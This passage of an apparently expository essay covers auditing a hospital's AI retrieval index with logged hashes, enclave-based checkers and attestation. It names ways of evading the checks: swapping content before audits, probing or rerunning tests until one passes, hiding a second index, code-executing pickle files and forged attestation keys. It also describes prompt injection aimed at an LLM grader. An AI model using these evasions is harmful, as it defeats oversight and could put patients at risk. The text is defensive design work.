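In a hypothetical example, a drug company offers the operator $60,000 to leave warnings about its product out of the index for a month. If there is a 10% chance of an audit, an 80% chance that the auditor recognizes the omission, and a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $80,000, so an operator that cares only about money would decline the offer.

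Without an earlier commitment, the operator can put the warnings back when the auditor announces a visit. The auditor then finds a sound index, and d falls to almost zero. More frequent audits would make little difference. A logged root prevents the swap, because the operator would need a snapshot that contains the warnings but has the same root as the one without them. This works only if the root reaches the log, or the clinics' own records, before the operator learns of the audit.

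The operator could instead claim to have lost the archive. If R is the penalty for failing to produce it, a guilty operator will choose whichever costs less, and the condition becomes

a × min(d × F, R) > G

If R, the penalty for a lost archive, is $100,000, the expected cost of cheating falls to $10,000 and the offer is again worth taking. In this example, R has to exceed $600,000 to deter cheating. A penalty that large is harsh for an honest operator whose disks fail, so the hospital should have an independent custodian keep an encrypted second copy.

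If the auditor examines one of the month's 720 hourly snapshots at random, shorter periods of cheating are harder to catch. But if the drug company pays by the hour, an hour of cheating earns $83 and has an expected cost of $111, so it still loses money. Occasional audits, like proofs on demand, do little against a single targeted change. Someone who wants a particular patient to receive a wrong dose may need to change the index for only an hour, which is 1/720 as likely to be caught as a month of cheating. They may also not care about fines, and a fine does little to deter an operator that couldn't pay it.

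### Sending a program to read the index

The idea of attesting to what a system does, instead of exactly which software it runs, dates back to at least 2004, when Sadeghi and Stüble published *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. They warned that companies could use attestation to shut out alternative operating systems, and that an update could lock users out of data tied to the old configuration. They argued that a verifier usually cares about a property, such as whether a platform keeps its processes strictly separate. In their proposal, a trusted third party evaluates a configuration and certifies that it has the property, and the platform can then prove the property without revealing its configuration. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, summarised this as translating demanded properties into configurations and back. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that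 working out a platform's properties was difficult, if not impossible, in practice.

In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) proposed computing the answer on the machine itself, using a virtual machine, here a program that runs portable code such as Java's. A remote party first checks the virtual machine by ordinary attestation, then sends it code to analyse an application. The virtual machine runs the analysis and attests to the result. It can also attest to properties of the application's input. This would suit an index, since Haldar and colleagues criticised ordinary attestation for conveying nothing about the data a program is working on.

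*PAL*M* (2026), a design for large generative models, describes property attestation in which a trusted authority supplies the reference values for each property. For the hospital's index, the authority would have to supply a new value every hour. Running the analysis in an enclave avoids this, because the verifier then needs a reference value only for the checker.

Imamura describes such a checker, mainly for source code, but the design also allows other private files, such as model weights. Applied to the hospital's index, it would work like this:

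1. The checker reads the snapshot inside an enclave and computes the root itself.
2. It runs the agreed tests and obtains a verdict.
3. It puts H(root, test settings, verdict) in a hardware report.
4. The verifier confirms the checker's measurement from its public source code or binary, and recomputes the hash in the report.
5. It compares the root with the one reported by the enclave that answers questions.

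As Imamura points out, a human certifier's signature shows only that the certifier signed, whereas the checker's report shows that the inspection took place. Imamura's prototype uses Intel SGX to run a syntax check and a security scanner on Python scripts. It only produces the certificates, so it doesn't demonstrate the comparison with a running service.

The value of a verdict depends on how often the test is wrong. Suppose 2% of snapshots contain something harmful, and the test passes 20% of these and 95% of the sound ones. After a pass,

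P(harmful | pass) = (0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.4%

The root alone would have left the verifier's estimate at 2%. A verdict that didn't include the root could also have left it there, because the operator could pass the test with one index and serve another.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for AI safety tests. An auditor and a regulator agree on test code and data. The auditor encrypts these and sends them to a fresh enclave, and the model's owner does the same with the model. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result and publishes a report that ties it to hashes of the model, code and data. When people later use the model, the serving enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the report and stops if they differ. Users can therefore tell that the result belongs to the model they are using, although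 the hash reveals nothing about how the model behaves.

The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a test of general knowledge, the model scored 51.4% inside the enclave and 52.6% outside it on the same number of processor cores, a difference well within sampling error. An uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU) scored 58.9%. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the unprotected processor and $0.12 on the GPU. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, which matches the unprotected processor instead.

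Suppose the hospital tests each snapshot with 500 questions and the model answers each in 200 tokens. At the speeds Schnabl and colleagues measured, writing the answers would take about 15 hours in their enclave, far too long for an hourly index, but just over eight minutes on the GPU. Even with the 63% loss of throughput that Schambach and colleagues measured for a protected GPU, the answers would take about 22 minutes. Checks that don't need a language model, such as looking for withdrawn texts or comparing doses with a table, should be much faster.

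A guardrail avoids retesting the index because it checks each answer as the service produces it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail*, running the agent and guardrail in an enclave added 34% to response times on average, and producing a hardware report took another tenth of a second. The enclave needed a machine that cost only $0.19 an hour, though that was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the agent. None of these three prototypes examined a retrieval index, so the hospital would have to build and test its own checker.

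### What a passing result leaves open

A report can be valid even if the test behind it is weak. The guardrail researchers simulated 210 attempts to tamper with the guardrail's code, the attestation document or the response, and verification detected all of them. But the content filter they used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. These figures come from chatbot conversations, and a filter for medical text could be better or worse. If it had the same false alarm rate, it would flag about 115,000 sound chunks in the hospital's corpus. Comparing doses with a reference table would probably produce fewer false alarms, but it would cover only the drugs in the table.

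If the test is public, the operator can also run it privately and adjust the index until it passes, just as a developer can practise getting past an open-source guardrail. Schnabl and colleagues keep the test data secret to prevent cheating, but clinics then can't judge the test themselves and have to trust the people who agreed on it. Even if the test is secret, an operator who sees a new score every hour can change a few documents, check whether the score changes and gradually work out what the test contains. The checker should therefore report only a pass or a fail and draw new questions for each run.

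New questions also make planted passages harder to hide. If a false passage affects one in 1,000 of the questions that clinics ask, a random set of 500 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them:

P = 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

After 24 hourly runs with new questions, the chance that at least one question was affected by the passage is above 99.99%, though the test must still detect the wrong answer. If the passage affects only one question in a million, the chance over those 24 runs is about 1.2%.

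Random questions create another problem, because the operator may run the test repeatedly and publish only a pass. Imamura points out that one audit's verdict does not rule out failures in other audits, and recommends that verifiers specify which audits they require. A bad snapshot that passes one run in three has a 98% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. If the checker chooses its questions using the root, rerunning the test on the same snapshot changes nothing, but the operator can still get new questions for the same texts by changing the salts, which changes the root. To prevent this, the checker should choose the questions using a random number that an independent source publishes after the hospital has logged the root.

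If the checker uses a language model to read the documents, the documents may contain instructions aimed at that model. Bicakci expects some grant applicants to hide text telling the model to give them the highest score, and records such text so that an auditor can see the attempt. The ingestion gate's cleaning would remove hidden text from the hospital's documents, but not instructions written in ordinary prose.

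The hardware is also vulnerable. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. An operator with the checker in its own server room could use a stolen key to forge a pass, so Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider, with no reason to cheat either side. If the chipmaker later revokes a vulnerable version of its technology, certificates issued under that version become invalid. The hospital would then have to rerun the checker, which for old snapshots again requires the archive.

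### A second index that nobody measured

Suppose the hospital's enclave loads the approved snapshot and reports its root correctly, but also retrieves passages from a small database of a drug company's promotional texts. The root, the log and the checker's verdict are all genuine, but they establish only that the approved index is present and don't rule out a second one.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes this limit for a protocol in which a trusted issuer signs the link between a request to a language-model service and its response. The signature doesn't prove that the response is true, that the service used particular model weights, or that no prompt, retrieval or policy system was hidden. If the issuer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the issuer signed. A record that lists an approved root has the same weakness unless a measured program produced it and the verifier knows what else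 that program can read.

Extra text could come from a network connection, another file, a store of old answers or an instruction in a configuration file. Xie and colleagues show how to control the network connection. Their relay's measured image fixes every destination the enclave can send a request's contents to, and the untrusted host's control messages have no field that could contain an address. The hospital's program could likewise allow only the loaded snapshot to supply passages, and keep the model's standing instructions inside the measured image.

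In Guan's protocol, a client can name certain fields of a request, and the signature then also covers which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't add one unnoticed. The hospital's manifest could make omissions explicit in a similar way, by naming every permitted source of text and listing "none" for a second index and for outside tools. The measured program would have to enforce that list, and someone would have to check that it does.

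A snapshot could even include a second index. The guardrail researchers warn that an unmeasured agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and they suggest limiting developers to prompts that can't execute. An index file can create the same risk if its format, like Python's pickle, can run commands while a program loads the file. A malicious snapshot in that format could change how an approved program behaves, so the hospital should store its snapshots in a data-only format.

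The verifier needs the measurement of the program's code to know that the service searches only one index. It also needs the root hash to identify that index.

### What published roots reveal

A root doesn't contain any documents, but people can learn about an index's contents by comparing roots. If two hospitals build unsalted snapshots from the same documents with the same deterministic software, their roots match, and anyone can see that they use the same corpus. Someone who suspects that a private index holds only published guidelines could build that index and compare the roots. Secret salts prevent both comparisons.

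Separate roots also show which part of the snapshot has changed, and a return to an earlier root shows that the hospital has reversed an update. The hospital can hide these patterns by using new salts and publishing a new version every hour, even when nothing has changed, but clients then can't tell when the texts have stayed the same. Urgent withdrawals published between scheduled updates would still stand out, but hiding them wouldn't justify delaying a corrected dose.

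Signed records of individual answers can also reveal patterns, because identical requests would produce identical hashes. Guan recommends unpredictable nonces to make these records harder to link. The random salt that a clinic sends with each question serves the same purpose.

A checker's verdict can reveal more about the corpus than a root does. If the checker published a separate score for each medical specialty every hour, outsiders could see which parts of the corpus the hospital was changing. A malicious test could encode a patient's name in the digits of a score. The hospital should inspect the checker's code before giving it access to the corpus, but it may not be allowed to see the secret test data. Limiting the verdict to pass or fail reduces the leak to one bit per run. Hourly runs could still leak 8,760 bits a year, enough for about 1,000 characters of text, but a test that sent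 messages this way would probably fail so often that the hospital would notice.
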